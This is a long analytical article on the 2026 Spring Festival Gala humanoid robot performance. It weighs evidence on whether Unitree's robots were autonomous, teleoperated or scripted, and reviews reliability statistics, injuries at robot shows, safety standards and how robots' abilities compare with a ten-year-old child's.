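| The robot chooses its moves | it blocks high because a pupil has struck high | the evidence points against it |
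| The robot understands a new situation and makes a plan | it finds a table missing and works out what to do instead | none |

A modern washing machine has the first two abilities to a limited degree. It runs unattended and redistributes an unbalanced load, but a person chooses the programme.

### What Unitree claimed

Unitree's press release uses the phrase "fully autonomous" at the end of a passage about localization and motion control. Unitree wrote that better algorithms for both let the robots change formation quickly and accurately, "ultimately realizing" the first fully autonomous performance of its kind. On this reading, the robots were autonomous because they kept their own balance and found their own places, and Unitree wrote nothing about them choosing what to do.

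A later Unitree post offers another clue to what the company means by "fully autonomous". On 27 November 2026, Unitree presented Embodied Avatar V3.0 Guardian, a teleoperation system in which a robot copies a person's whole-body movements. InternetUA's *Китайський гуманоїд Embodied Avatar V3.0 Guardian від Unitree Robotics побоксував із ведмедем* (2026) quotes the post, which offers teleoperation "in addition to fully autonomous mode". "Fully autonomous" there means that no person is at the controls. The post came nine months after the gala and concerns a different product, but it is the closest thing to a definition from Unitree.

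Many readers will have understood much more than that. Daily Dot (2026) called the robots "fully autonomous machines" in its own voice, though it then noted that there were still sceptics. CGTN took the performance as proof that the industry had moved from "pre-programmed 'puppets'" to autonomous machines with robust stability algorithms. But a robot can be very stable while following a programme from start to finish.

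Gizmodo's main complaint was that the *South China Morning Post* had quoted Unitree's claim and, as far as Gizmodo could tell, made no attempt to check it. That left only the word of Unitree, which had a strong incentive to talk up its robots. The complaint is fair and still stands, because no outside check of the gala robots appears to have been published since.

### Was anyone steering the robots?

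The most direct allegation came four days after the show, when *China's AI Robot Spectacle Masks Harsh Commercial Realities, Experts Say* (Zhuang, 2026) quoted Frank Tian Xie, a business professor at the University of South Carolina Aiken, as saying that people had operated some of the robots by remote control. Xie did not specify which robots, and four companies had machines in the gala. The article gives no source for his claim. It appeared in an outlet of the Epoch Media Group, which is strongly hostile to the Chinese government.

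Zhuang also mentions online footage in which an operator with a controller shadows each robot from backstage, but does not identify the occasion, which weakens the evidence. The footage may not be from the gala, since the passage follows an account of robot races in 2025, including one in which a Unitree H1 ran into a human operator during a handover of the remote control. Even if it is from the gala, the operators might have been there only to stop a robot in an emergency.

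Geopolitechs also suggested "possibly remote control" but offered no evidence from the gala. It based its suspicion on a widely shared video of Tesla's Optimus robot raising its hands as if to take off a headset it wasn't wearing, which led people to suspect that a remote operator had just removed a real one.

The strongest reason for suspicion is that the gala's broadcaster, China Media Group, had shown the same model under remote control nine months earlier. In May 2025, it staged a televised fight night in Hangzhou with four of Unitree's G1s. People steered them, mostly with game-style controllers, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *China's humanoid robot fighting leagues, explained*.

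Wu BOT would have been much harder to steer. A person takes roughly a fifth of a second to react to what they see, and a robot running at 4 metres per second covers 80 cm in that time. Two dozen people with controllers would have struggled to weave their robots past one another and stop them on their marks.

A sensor suit avoids some of this difficulty because the robot copies the wearer directly. In Unitree's November video, a robot repeated an operator's flip and landed on its feet. Unitree says the delay is 80 milliseconds in the faster mode and about 100 in the standard one. As with the live test of Extreme-RGMT, footage showing only the robot would not reveal the operator. But the operator has to do the flip too. To run Wu BOT this way, Unitree would have needed acrobats backstage who could turn seven and a half times in an Airflare and flip three times in a row on one leg. The acrobats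 would also have needed a launcher for the highest jumps. One acrobat could have driven many robots at once in the unison passages, but a recording of that acrobat would have worked as well, without the delay or the risk of the acrobat slipping during the show.

Wang Xingxing said that operators don't need to watch each robot. This is consistent with a stored routine, but it also suggests that there were operators, who presumably started the act and could stop it. Staff also denied any remote control at the later Temple of Heaven show. All these statements come from people with a stake in the answer. The difficulty of steering the robots throughout the act is a stronger argument against remote control, but it doesn't apply to an operator taking over one robot for a few seconds.

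### Why a scripted move still needs feedback

The robots' trajectory was almost certainly predetermined, but a robot that only played it back would soon fall over. Geopolitechs, however, argued that robots on such a stage do not need to adapt and "simply execute a predetermined trajectory".

A robot tipping over the edge of its foot behaves roughly like a pendulum standing on its end. If nothing corrects it, its lean grows as

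lean after *t* seconds = starting lean × cosh(*t* × √(*g*/*h*))

Here, *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared, and *h* is the height of the centre of mass, about 0.7 metres for a G1. After the first few tenths of a second, cosh grows almost exponentially. A lean of 1 degree becomes 3.3 degrees after half a second and about 21 degrees after one second. Flat feet give a standing robot some margin, but a robot that lands on one leg and has to jump again has very little.

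The errors also differ from one performance to the next. A pupil hits a staff a little harder, a shoe grips a little less, or a battery is a little emptier than in rehearsal. Engineers can finalize the reference motion in November, but they can't know then which motor commands these differences will require in February. If the gala policy ran at the usual 50 steps per second, each robot computed 3,000 sets of joint commands a minute, using its latest sensor readings for each set.

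The gala stage was easier than a building site, but its moving modules and slippery glass made it harder than Geopolitechs suggested. Geopolitechs also described the floor as perfectly flat and high in friction, though in an interview in the same article, Lian Yingying of Unitree's team mentions the "ever-changing stage terrain".

Franco Chiam, a vice-president at IDC, distinguished control of the body from the choice of movements. Chiam judged the robots "physically autonomous in movement" but "largely pre-programmed and choreographed for the specific event". This is probably the most accurate short description of the act. Chiam cites no source for it, but it matches the accounts of the people who made the show.

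Teleoperated robots also need feedback. In *TWIST*, a humanoid teleoperation system, a person supplies the movement and a learned controller moves the robot's whole body to follow it. If Unitree's robots had been remotely controlled at the gala, they would still have needed nearly all the balance control that made the act impressive.

### Who chose the moves

Unitree's staff and the gala's directors chose the robots' moves during the months of preparation. Chi Yuhan, of the gala's technical arts team, said even the comic moments of the mock duel were carefully scripted.

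Zhuang, citing *Beijing Daily*, writes that one of the companies built a full-size replica of the gala stage in an empty factory and marked the floor in one-metre squares, so that a robot's backflip would land inside its assigned square. The company isn't named, but the detail fits Wu BOT. Because the landing squares were assigned in advance, the robots weren't deciding for themselves whether to do a backflip.

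The robot and pupil had rehearsed the exchanges in the staff fights, so the robot could raise its staff at the right moment without seeing the pupil. These fights were still the most likely place for the robot to make decisions on the spot, because a fighter normally has to react to blows they can't predict. The robot may have seen the pupil, but the footage doesn't settle this, because a well-rehearsed fight would look the same either way.

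The table vaults are a similar case. CGTN presented them as evidence that the robots could quickly judge their position relative to an obstacle and adjust their gait. A robot that knows its own position on the stage and has the table's position in memory can do this without perceiving the table. Moving the table half a metre just before the vault would have helped show whether the robots were perceiving it.

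If the cluster control system scheduled the robots live, as Unitree says, it may have changed a robot's timing or path during the act. That would be a limited choice about how to carry out the programme rather than about which moves to perform.

There is also no sign that the robots could have coped with a situation nobody had prepared for. According to Chen and colleagues, Goldman Sachs concluded shortly after the gala that the shows demonstrated major progress in hardware and whole-body control, but that real AI ability still needed verification. Hong Liu (2026), at Fudan University in Shanghai, reached much the same view in *Has China already secured its ticket to the era of widespread robotics?* Liu credited the robots with a breakthrough from "movable" to "stable" but still saw a gap in open settings, because a stage is a controlled environment.

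### Galbot's robot and the walnuts

A bolder claim was made about another robot at the gala, Galbot's machine, nicknamed Xiao Gai, which appeared with the comic actors Shen Teng and Ma Li. It rolled walnuts in its left hand while handing over water with its right, folded clothes, skewered sausages, picked up broken glass and fetched goods from a shelf.

Five days before the show, Galbot's founder, Wang He, said in an interview carried by CCTV+'s *China-Spring Festival Gala/Humanoid Robot* (2026) that the robot used neither pre-recorded movements nor remote control, "unlike traditional dance robots". He credited the company's own AI model, AstraBrain, with understanding the surroundings and people's instructions. After the gala, he told Chen and colleagues that the robot had made its decisions in real time. Glass breaks differently every time, clothes never lie in quite the same way, and the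 walnuts' centre of gravity shifts as they turn.

This is a good argument that a fixed recording would not work, but it doesn't show that the robot made every kind of decision. Luan Qing, a vice-president of Galbot, explained that the robot learned the walnut skill through reinforcement learning in simulation, then practiced with real walnuts. A model then made very fast adjustments to the force and angle of the fingers. This is feedback control, much like what keeps a G1 balanced, but applied to a hand. Picking up shards also requires the robot to locate each piece and decide how to approach it. But the script already specified that there would be glass and that the robot would clear it up.

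The larger problem is that Xiao Gai appeared in a short film. Chen and colleagues' report calls it a "micro-film", and the walnuts take up only one or two shots. A film crew can repeat a scene until it works. If a robot succeeds at a task in only 30 percent of its attempts, the chance of at least one good take in five is

1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83%

Nothing published shows how many takes Galbot needed, and it may have needed only one. The film shows that the robot did these things at least once if nobody was steering it, but that too rests on Galbot's word alone. The robots in Wu BOT had far less to decide, but they most likely performed live, with no second take.

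### Robots that choose their own punches

On 7 September 2026, seven months after the gala, Unitree announced robots that choose their own moves. It released a video of two humanoids fighting under the control of an AI model called UnifoLM-X2-1.0. According to Yicai, the company claimed this was the first fully autonomous humanoid fight driven in real time by a world model. A *world model* is a network that predicts what will happen next, including the effects of the robot's own actions. In a fight, it might predict that a punch now would meet a raised guard but a step to the side would create an opening.

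The robots punched, blocked, dodged and switched between attack and defence without remote control or a preset script, according to Shen (2026), in *首次实现全自主搏击 宇树科技发布世界模型驱动人形机器人*, a report from Unitree's home province. Wang Xingxing said at a forum on 5 November that the model takes in camera images and makes the decisions directly, according to Global Times' *Unitree founder explains why robot fighting is less entertaining than before* (2026). He said the robots have a dozen to about 20 actions to choose from and could in theory load hundreds or thousands.

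An exchange of five moves can go about 250,000 ways (12⁵) with a dozen actions and 3.2 million ways (20⁵) with twenty, too many for a choreographer to prepare for. If the claim is right, these robots had the ability that the gala robots lacked, and the model did the job that people with controllers had done in May 2025.

Wang said in November that Unitree had first got two robots to choose their own punches "over the past one or two months", which roughly matches the September video. The company is therefore unlikely to have had 24 robots doing so next to children at the gala in February. Wang's dates are stronger evidence than any sceptic's comment, because he had the most reason to claim otherwise.

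The fight is still a narrow setting. Each robot has one opponent and one aim, set in advance, and it chooses from a list that engineers drew up. Unitree nevertheless said the result confirmed the basic feasibility of deploying humanoids with world models on a large scale, which is a broad conclusion to draw from a boxing video. The video also has the same weakness as the gala claim, because the company made it, chose what to show and released it.

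### What would settle the question

An independent test would have to treat the four abilities separately, with outsiders choosing the conditions and publishing every attempt, including the failures.

Testers could check whether anyone is steering the robots by cutting the radio link for 30 seconds after the start signal. Robots with a stored routine would carry on, because their clocks would barely drift in that time, while robots that depended on an operator would stop or go wrong. Engineers would first have to switch off any automatic halt on loss of signal, so the test would need a stage clear of people.

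Balance and position are the easiest to check. Testers could push a robot, put a mat under one foot or start it 30 cm from its mark. A robot with position feedback would return to its proper place within a few moves, while one that only replays its steps would stay 30 cm off.

A coin toss is enough to test whether the robot chooses its own moves. An adult in padding would attack high or low depending on the toss, which nobody on the robot's team would see in advance. A robot with a fixed routine would block correctly about half the time, and its chance of ten correct blocks in a row would be 1 in 1,024. Passing would show only that the robot can choose between two prepared responses, which the gala footage doesn't show.

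Testing whether a robot can handle new situations takes many more trials. Shen reports that Wang himself has proposed a standard, under which a robot should complete about 80 percent of the tasks it is given in 80 percent of unfamiliar environments. Even a test in 50 unfamiliar rooms chosen by outsiders would give only a rough answer. If the robot met the standard in 40 of them, its true success rate in such rooms could plausibly be anywhere from about 67 to 89 percent.

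The tests of steering and balance wouldn't require much from Unitree. Many laboratories already own a G1, and if the company released one of the gala policies and the details of the upgraded motors, those laboratories could try to push the robot out of position themselves.

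## Reliability and the risk to people nearby

Until an independent laboratory runs such tests, the broadcast remains the main public evidence of how reliable the gala robots were. The act "went off without a hitch", according to BGR's *China's Robot Demonstration Feels Like Something From A Sci-Fi Nightmare*, and Wang and Chi both said that the fall in the drunken boxing was scripted. But robots with a surprisingly high failure rate could still get through one performance without a fault.

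### What one clean performance proves

Suppose that each of the 24 G1s has the same probability, *p*, of an unplanned fall during the act, and that one robot's fall doesn't make another's more likely. The chance that all 24 finish is (1 − *p*)²⁴. If *p* were 20 percent, a clean show would happen only about once in 200 attempts, so a rate that high is hard to believe. If *p* were 5 percent, it would happen 29 percent of the time, which is unremarkable. Statisticians often draw the line at the rate that would give the observed result a 5 percent chance:

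(1 − *p*)²⁴ = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/24) ≈ 0.117

The 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 12 percent per robot. The true rate may be far lower, but the show alone can't establish that, or even rule out the 9 percent failure rate that OmniXtreme had in its trials on a real G1.

Assuming independence favors Unitree. The robots shared a floor, a control system and probably a policy, so one software error or slippery patch could have brought down several at once. If either all of them or none would fall, the show would count as one trial instead of 24, and the upper bound would be 95 percent.

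Rehearsal results would narrow the range a great deal. The rehearsals in this table are invented to show the effect.

| Evidence | Robot performances | Unplanned falls | Upper bound per robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gala only | 24 | 0 | 11.7% |
| Gala and 10 clean rehearsals | 264 | 0 | 1.1% |
| Gala and 50 clean rehearsals | 1,224 | 0 | 0.24% |
| Gala and 50 rehearsals with 10 falls | 1,224 | 10 | 1.4% |

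Only rehearsals of the finished routine should count as evidence of reliability, because an early fall may have involved software the team has since replaced. Chi mentioned one fall in rehearsal, but neither Unitree nor the broadcaster appears to have published a count. For a 95 percent chance that no robot falls on the night, each robot's failure rate must be about 0.2 percent or less. The team would need 59 clean run-throughs in a row to demonstrate that 95 percent chance.

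### How the stage helped

Any rate measured this way would apply only to that routine on that stage. Months of preparation had made the floor and the pupils predictable, and Unitree could drop or repair any move that kept failing. Stage lighting also follows the same cues every time, though this matters less to robots that locate themselves by laser than to those that rely on cameras.

*Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder* (Koetsier, 2026) cites Erikk Cass of iMerit, which prepares AI training data, as saying that children, pets, clutter, changing light and half-hidden objects make homes harder for robots. Cass thinks humanoids are about ten years behind self-driving cars in the systems that collect failures and learn from them. His company stands to gain if robot makers agree, but his list of difficulties is hard to dispute.

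### Falls away from the gala

On 21 October 2026, Unitree presented the H2-X, a version of the H2 for security and rescue work that it calls the "Kung Fu Legend Guardian". In the launch video, the robot kicked in a car door, lifted the front of a car and somersaulted off a platform about 4 metres high. Unitree gave a maximum operating time of eight hours, compared with three for the H2, according to Global Times' *Unitree unveils H2-X 'Kung Fu Legend Guardian'* (2026). Free Press Journal's *'Please Use The Robot Safely & In A Friendly Manner'* (2026) notes that the eight hours refer to standing. It is unclear whether anyone was steering the robot in the video.

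The next day, an H2-X attempted a side flip in front of an audience at Unitree's partner conference in Hangzhou. It lost its balance on landing and fell on its side, and one lower leg came off at the joint and dropped onto the mat, according to Bianews's *宇树机器人侧空翻表演甩断腿* (2026). Unitree had been advertising the robot's resistance to impact. Global Times reported that the company had not commented publicly three days after the fall.

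A drop from 4 metres ends at about 8.9 metres per second, while a flip that lifts the body half a metre ends at about 3.1, with an eighth of the energy. The robot therefore probably broke in a much gentler landing than the one in the video. The most likely explanation is that the force came from the side, because a knee that bends forwards and backwards can absorb a straight landing but not a sideways one. One fall isn't enough to estimate a failure rate, because nobody has published the number of successful attempts. But it shows that a failed flip can scatter heavy parts, which is a risk to people standing next to the robot.

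Humanoid robots had trouble stopping before the World Humanoid Robot Games in August. *Robot Crashes Into Electrical Box in Viral Video* (Wells, 2026) describes a Unitree robot that ran into an electrical box and collapsed, and another video in which a robot hit a wall and sparks flew from its chest. Open Magazine's *Robot Olympics, Human Problems* describes a sprint test in which a humanoid failed to slow down before the end of the track. An AI-written summary in the OECD's *Humanoid Robot Malfunctions and Crashes During Beijing Robotics Events* (2026) also mentions robots that thrashed about or broke at the waist. Some of these reports may describe the same crash.

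At the Games, Tiangong Ultra won the 100-metre final for large robots in 8.64 seconds, according to Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026). Inami and colleagues' G1 fell in its 400-metre semifinal. Xinhua's *IPO, athletic feats and mass deployment show China's robot momentum* (2026) reports that there were 2,056 robots from 666 teams. No total for falls or human interventions seems to have been published. Viral crash videos and launch videos are both selective, so neither shows how often the robots fail.

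### The danger to the children

A 35 kg robot running at 4 metres per second has a kinetic energy of

½ × 35 × 4² = 280 joules

The same robot would have this energy after falling 82 cm. Its hard surface makes a collision with it more dangerous than the ones children often have with each other in playgrounds, even though a pupil of equal weight and speed would have the same energy. If the robot hit a stationary 35 kg child and the two moved on together, about 140 joules would go into deforming the child, the robot or both. The average force would be 1,400 newtons if that energy were absorbed over 10 cm, and 7,000 newtons if it were absorbed over 2 cm.

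A weapon carries less energy but concentrates it on a small area. The half-kilogram staff from the earlier example has only about 19 joules when swung from one end at 10 radians per second, but its tip moves at 15 metres per second.

Tangermann (2026), in *Chinese Robots Can Now Run Up Walls*, wrote that the organizers were confident enough to put the children's well-being "on the line". The degree of risk depended on the safeguards, and little about them is public.

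| Safeguard | What is known | What is not |
|---|---|---|
| Props | ICCSD describes the pupils' staffs as soft | the material of the robots' weapons |
| Yielding joints | CGTN credits "compliant control" in the staff scenes | any limit on force |
| Spacing | one company, possibly Unitree, assigned landing squares for backflips | the minimum distance from a child, and the robots' speed at that distance |
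| Practice | Fu Liyuan started at a distance and moved closer in stages | how many run-throughs the children did |
| Emergency stop | both models come with a hand-held controller | who could stop the robots, and how quickly |
| Detecting people | the robots carried LiDAR | whether they would have stopped for a child in the wrong place |

A live broadcast with more than 80 children probably had an emergency plan, so the gaps in the table don't show that the organizers neglected safety. The last row is still a concern because a policy trained to return to its reference motion may correct for contact with a child as it would for any other push, unless engineers have added a way to recognize people.

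### Injuries at ordinary shows

The best-documented injury happened three months before the gala. On 12 November 2025, a staff member at a science museum in Xiangyang, in central China, steered a robot towards a visiting kindergarten group. The robot took two steps, raised a leg and spun, and its foot hit a five-year-old girl in the mouth. She lost four milk teeth, one on the spot and three later, and needed three stitches, according to 紫牛新闻's *5岁女童科技馆看表演遭机器人踢中面部，四颗牙齿脱落 赔偿金额中未来美容修复成争议焦点* (2026).

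The museum said the operator had misjudged the safe distance. The girl's mother said there had been no barrier, warning line or attendant. The company that ran the show confirmed to 中国新闻周刊 that the robot was a Unitree (*5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应：是宇树机器人*, 2026). Local officials said staff had been testing it for a show not yet open to the public, but the mother said the children had come specifically to see robots perform. Yangcheng Evening News (2026) reported that the parties settled in August 2026.

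Other cases involve less serious injuries, and the make of the robot is often less certain.

| Date and place | What happened | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025, a motion-capture test | a robot copied an engineer's kick and hit him in the groin | Unitree G1 |
| February 2026, Chengdu | a robot left its planned path and knocked over an elderly spectator, who suffered bruising | make not named, about 1.6 m tall |
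| 21 March 2026, Shaanxi | a dancing robot's arm hit a boy in the face | believed to be a G1 |
| June 2026, Urumqi, Xinjiang | a roundhouse kick hit a boy in the stomach | probably a G1 |

*Elon Musk laughs as rival Chinese humanoid robot kicks its teleoperator* (Lam, 2025) describes the first case, and 中国新闻周刊 reported the Chengdu case. The Chengdu robot was probably neither a G1 nor an H2, because its height matches neither model. In Shaanxi, the robot's arms reached past the cordon around it. Handlers pulled the robot back and it continued its routine, according to NDTV. NDTV also reported that the boy in Urumqi was not seriously hurt, though his mother complained that staff reacted slowly. The AI Incident Database lists the Urumqi case too.

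Unitree robots have also had near misses. heise's *Malfunction* describes an H1 that lashed out while hanging from a test frame, until engineers switched it off. UNN's *Chinese Unitree robot attacked dancers during a performance in Beijing* reports that organizers in a Beijing park cut the power to a Unitree robot after it started flailing next to human dancers.

In each of the incidents in Xiangyang, Shaanxi and Urumqi, the robot hit a child who was standing within reach of a planned or commanded move, and there is no sign that it had lost its balance. Better motion control would not have prevented these collisions, and a more powerful kick would have made them worse. The gala pupils were safer mainly because they knew what the robots would do.

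These cases don't give an injury rate either. Wang estimated in October that 10,000 to 20,000 G1s had been built since May 2024, so reported injuries are few relative to the number of robots. But nobody publishes how many hours the robots spend near the public, and minor injuries may never reach the news.

An amusement park manager told 中国新闻周刊 that anyone who could afford a robot could start putting on shows. The manager's park allows only four trained operators to run its robots, posts a safety attendant at every show and clears the crowd before large movements. These rules are sensible, but the park made them itself, and the industry had no common rule on viewing distance or on whether operators need a licence.

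### Why a stop button is not enough

Cutting the power usually makes a robot arm that is bolted to the floor safer, but a humanoid without power collapses. If a G1's centre of mass drops by 60 cm, the fall releases about 200 joules, and the robot can hit anyone within about 1.3 metres. In a controlled stop, a robot moving at 4 metres per second and slowing by 2 metres per second every second takes two seconds to stop and travels 4 metres. If the operator needs half a second to press the button, the robot travels another 2 metres.

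One alternative is to put the robot into a stable posture early. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a humanoid from the American company Agility Robotics that drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner. This works for a robot carrying boxes, but a robot halfway through a backflip has to finish the flip before it can kneel.

IEEE (2025) found that most robot standards assume a machine that is fixed in place or stable when it stands still. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is writing a standard for robots that must balance actively, *Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, which was still a committee draft in June 2026. The work began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable, according to Novanta, a supplier taking part in the work.

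Even the finished standard would not cover a show like Wu BOT. It applies to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, and it leaves out robots whose speed and direction are controlled solely by an operator. For other settings, the draft refers to standards such as the older ISO 13482 for service robots. Most of the 121 studies reviewed in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) dealt with physical safety. Fewer covered standards or cybersecurity, although a hacked robot could also injure people.

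The first international standard for legged robots, which China announced in September 2026, measures how well they handle stairs, slopes, obstacles and whole tasks, according to China.com.cn's *全球首个腿式机器人国际标准发布* (2026). It is a performance standard, so a high score doesn't certify that a robot is safe around people.

China's first six national standards for humanoids take effect on 1 April 2027. Beijing Daily reports that they recommend a top speed of 0.5 metres per second near people. That is an eighth of the top speed Unitree gave for the gala. Because kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, a G1 moving at the recommended limit has about 4 joules instead of 280. However, a limit on walking speed doesn't restrict how fast a robot can kick, and the robot in Xiangyang had taken only two steps.

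## The comparison with a ten-year-old child, and what robots still cannot do

Around the time of the gala, an interviewer asked Wang Xingxing whether robot technology was like a child of ten or younger. Wang agreed that this was close, and put large-scale use three to five years away, or ten at most. TechNode attributed the comparison to Wang himself and left out "or younger", reporting that he called the technology "comparable to that of a 10-year-old child". His answer was a rough impression and was not based on any test comparing robots with children.

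A child's age is a fairly good guide to what the child can do, because children's abilities develop more or less together. Since a robot's abilities develop unevenly, the comparison with a ten-year-old has to be checked one ability at a time.

### The comparison, ability by ability

The gala robots were far better at acrobatics than almost any ten-year-old. But a child can walk, turn and dodge without rehearsing, while OmniXtreme's policy failed more often at unfamiliar walking and turning than at the flips it was trained on.

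Robots are much weaker at handling objects, as five tests from the autumn of 2026 show. The Californian company Figure sent robots running its Helix 2.5 model into 30 unfamiliar homes to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds, according to 爱范儿's *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026). In *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), researchers in Shanghai gave a real robot tabletop jobs such as storing things, preparing food and using tools. The robot in *HEIR* (2026) only had to pick things up and put them down.

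The other two tests took place in simulation. *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes the runner-up in the BEHAVIOR Challenge, a household-task competition. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose language model from OpenAI, steered a robot's arms without extra training.

| Test | Tasks | Trials | Success rate |
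|---|---|---|---|
| Figure, real homes | 3 kinds of chore | 420 | 56% |
| *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence*, real robot | 12 | 240 | 58% |
| *HEIR*, real robot, best model | 20 | 60 | 68% |
| He and colleagues, simulation | 100 | 2,000 | 41% |
| Zhang and colleagues, simulation | 42 | 2,100 | 22% |

These rates can't be used to rank the systems, because the tasks differ so much. Figure's result is the most impressive, because its robots had no training in those homes and only finished tasks counted, according to Salvador's *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (2026). However, the company ran the test itself. *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (智东西, 2026) reports that in Figure's footage, a robot that failed to grasp an object tried again from another angle, but folding four towels took more than five minutes. A ten-year-old who can fold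 towels at home can fold them faster than that, even at a friend's house.

Engineers call this ability to handle new objects and places *generalization*. The models in *HEIR* at first generalized so poorly that the researchers saw no point in scoring them in ordinary household scenes, and the 68 percent came only after further training. Handling new objects on a familiar table is easier. In *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026), a robot scored 82.5 percent on long tasks with objects it had not seen in training, over ten trials per task. That score gives credit for each completed step, so the robot may have finished fewer than 82.5 percent of the tasks.

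Robots come closest to a ten-year-old in following instructions. The American company Physical Intelligence gave its model π0.7 sequences of three to six instructions in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were new to it. In the paper *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues report high success on these and on requests such as "pick up the object I would use to eat soup".

A model can understand a request and still fail to carry it out. In a task based on mahjong, GPT-6 Astra identified the tile that matched its opponent's but never completed the task in 50 attempts. The best specialized policy had a 90 percent success rate. Across all the tasks, Astra succeeded in 31 percent of trials with open-ended requests and 4 percent of trials that required precision.

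Robots also lag far behind children in learning from few examples. In *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks*, Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues (2026) trained their entry for the BEHAVIOR Challenge on 200 human demonstrations of each task, which took about 19.5 hours. One of those tasks is making microwave popcorn, which a child can learn by watching once or twice. When Zhang and colleagues gave Astra a single demonstration, its overall success rate did not improve.

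Spoken coaching is a more promising route. When asked to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, π0.7 completed only part of the task after a few failed attempts, but it did much better when a person talked it through each step, according to Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026). The company then used the spoken instructions from several such sessions to train a second model that took over the coaching. This is closer to how a child learns, although π0.7's training data already included two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer.

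### Why a flip can come before the laundry

Skills that come easily to a small child can be the hardest to build into a machine, which roboticists call Moravec's paradox, after Hans Moravec. For example, folding a shirt is much easier than a backflip for a person, but often harder for a robot.

A flip involves one body, which engineers know well enough to simulate, and the reference motion makes every attempt easy to score.

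A shirt can bend anywhere and its corners can be hidden in the folds, and the robot has to control it by touch as well as by sight. Physical Intelligence explains on its website that garments also differ in size and fabric, and that a slightly misplaced corner can spoil the fold. Many different movements can produce a folded shirt, so software can't judge the result by comparing the robot's joint angles with those in a table.

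The reference motion also indicates where the robot is in the routine. In housework, similar views may require different actions at different stages, as He and colleagues point out. For example, a closed cupboard looks the same before and after the plates are put away.

Chores are long, too. The human demonstrations in the BEHAVIOR Challenge lasted almost six minutes on average. Suppose a chore has 20 steps and the robot succeeds at each one 95 percent of the time. If it can't repair a mistake, its chance of finishing is

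0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%

To finish 80 percent of the time, the robot would need to succeed at each step 98.9 percent of the time. Alternatively, it could get better at recovering from failures. The Shanghai researchers had a robot make pour-over coffee, which took about four minutes, and studied two steps in which it handled the paper filter. After a failure, trying again worked in 14 of 100 trials at one step and 8 of 100 at the other. Adding a small network that took account of what the robot had just done raised these figures to 94 and 82.

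In the 20-step example, repairing 14 percent of mistakes raises the chance of finishing only from 36 to 42 percent, while repairing 94 percent raises it to 94 percent. The calculation is optimistic because the researchers measured the repair rates at particular steps of one task, but it still shows why a robot that makes mistakes may be useful if it can notice and correct them.

Robots can now fold some laundry. Ai and colleagues used Physical Intelligence's model π0.7 to fold shirts with a pair of heavy industrial arms for which they had collected no laundry data. It succeeded 80 percent of the time. Ten experienced operators who steered the same arms, and were also new to folding shirts with them, succeeded 80.6 percent of the time. But a company that uses Physical Intelligence's models to fold clothes for homes and laundromats still has remote specialists who step in. Folding any garment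 in any home with nobody on call remains much harder than folding shirts in a laboratory.

### Is the problem data, models or hands?

Wang has mostly blamed AI models for robots' limitations. At the World Robot Conference in Beijing in August 2025, he called robot hardware "more than adequate" and said AI lagged far behind (zhangxinyue, 2025, *Unitree CEO Says Humanoid Robots 'ChatGPT Moment' Could Arrive in 3–5 Years*). He also thought the industry paid too much attention to data.

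Wang mainly criticized the *vision-language-action model* (VLA), which takes in camera images and an instruction and outputs movements. Most companies were building such models. Wang called the design "relatively dumb" and preferred models trained on video, according to KrASIA's *Unitree’s founder disputes VLA consensus, backs video-trained models for robotics*. A month later he was less one-sided and named both good data and better models as the biggest challenges, according to TMTPost's *AI Has the Power to Transform Robotics* (2025).

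Lang Xianpeng, who heads autonomous driving at the carmaker Li Auto, replied in a post that large amounts of real-world data matter more than a model's design (summarized in Pandaily's *Li Auto SVP Responds to Unitree Founder’s Criticism of VLA Model*, 2025). Figure's test supports him. Its robots succeeded in only 9 percent of trials when the company left out its large collection of data on human behaviour, and in 56 percent when it included that data. The hardware, model design and data for the chores themselves were the same in both cases.

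The BEHAVIOR Challenge gives Wang some support, because all entrants had the same 200 demonstrations per task. The organizers' partial score is the share of a task's goals that the robot achieves. Over the 100 tasks, Larchenko and colleagues' VLA scored 0.392, while He and colleagues scored 0.615 with a model similar to the kind Wang favours, which predicts future video along with the robot's actions. The video model had already learned from a great deal of other data, so the gap may not come from design alone. On the real robot in *HEIR*, a VLA succeeded 41 times out of 60 and a video-based model 36 times, a difference too small to show which design is better.

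Ai and colleagues' experiments suggest that the two sides are arguing about parts of the same problem. Adding lower-quality recordings to the training data for folding laundry could make the model worse. But when they labelled each recording with its speed and quality, so that the model could tell good examples from bad ones, it kept improving as the data grew.

Liu Shaoshan, of the Shenzhen research institute, told Chen and colleagues that real progress in hands will decide whether robots enter everyday work, not another display of whole-body movement. He said a show proves that a robot can do something, but an employer asks whether it is worth using for years.

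One way to test his view is to let a person control the robot. If the person can do a chore with the robot's hands, the hands are good enough for it and the problem is the software. People using simple two-sided grippers by remote control had completed each of the 100 BEHAVIOR tasks 200 times, whereas He and colleagues' model finished 41 percent of its attempts. Software is therefore the larger problem for those chores. The test is limited because a simulator simplifies touch and the organizers presumably left out chores that grippers can't do. Liu may well be right about tasks like sewing on a button or finding a key in a pocket.

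Wang's view of the hardware suggests that Unitree may have put movement first because it could perfect and sell it while the AI for useful work caught up. An engineer at Noetix, another robot maker at the gala, argued more generally to Chen and colleagues that a reliable body and motion system are the physical basis of every other ability. This is true of a humanoid that has to stay upright while lifting a full pan. But the robot in the BEHAVIOR Challenge has a wheeled base, so much housework doesn't require legs.

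### Wang's forecasts and the "ChatGPT moment"

The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 turned language models into a mass product within months. Wang uses "ChatGPT moment" to mean a similar breakthrough in robotics, but he has changed both his definition and the date he gives for it.

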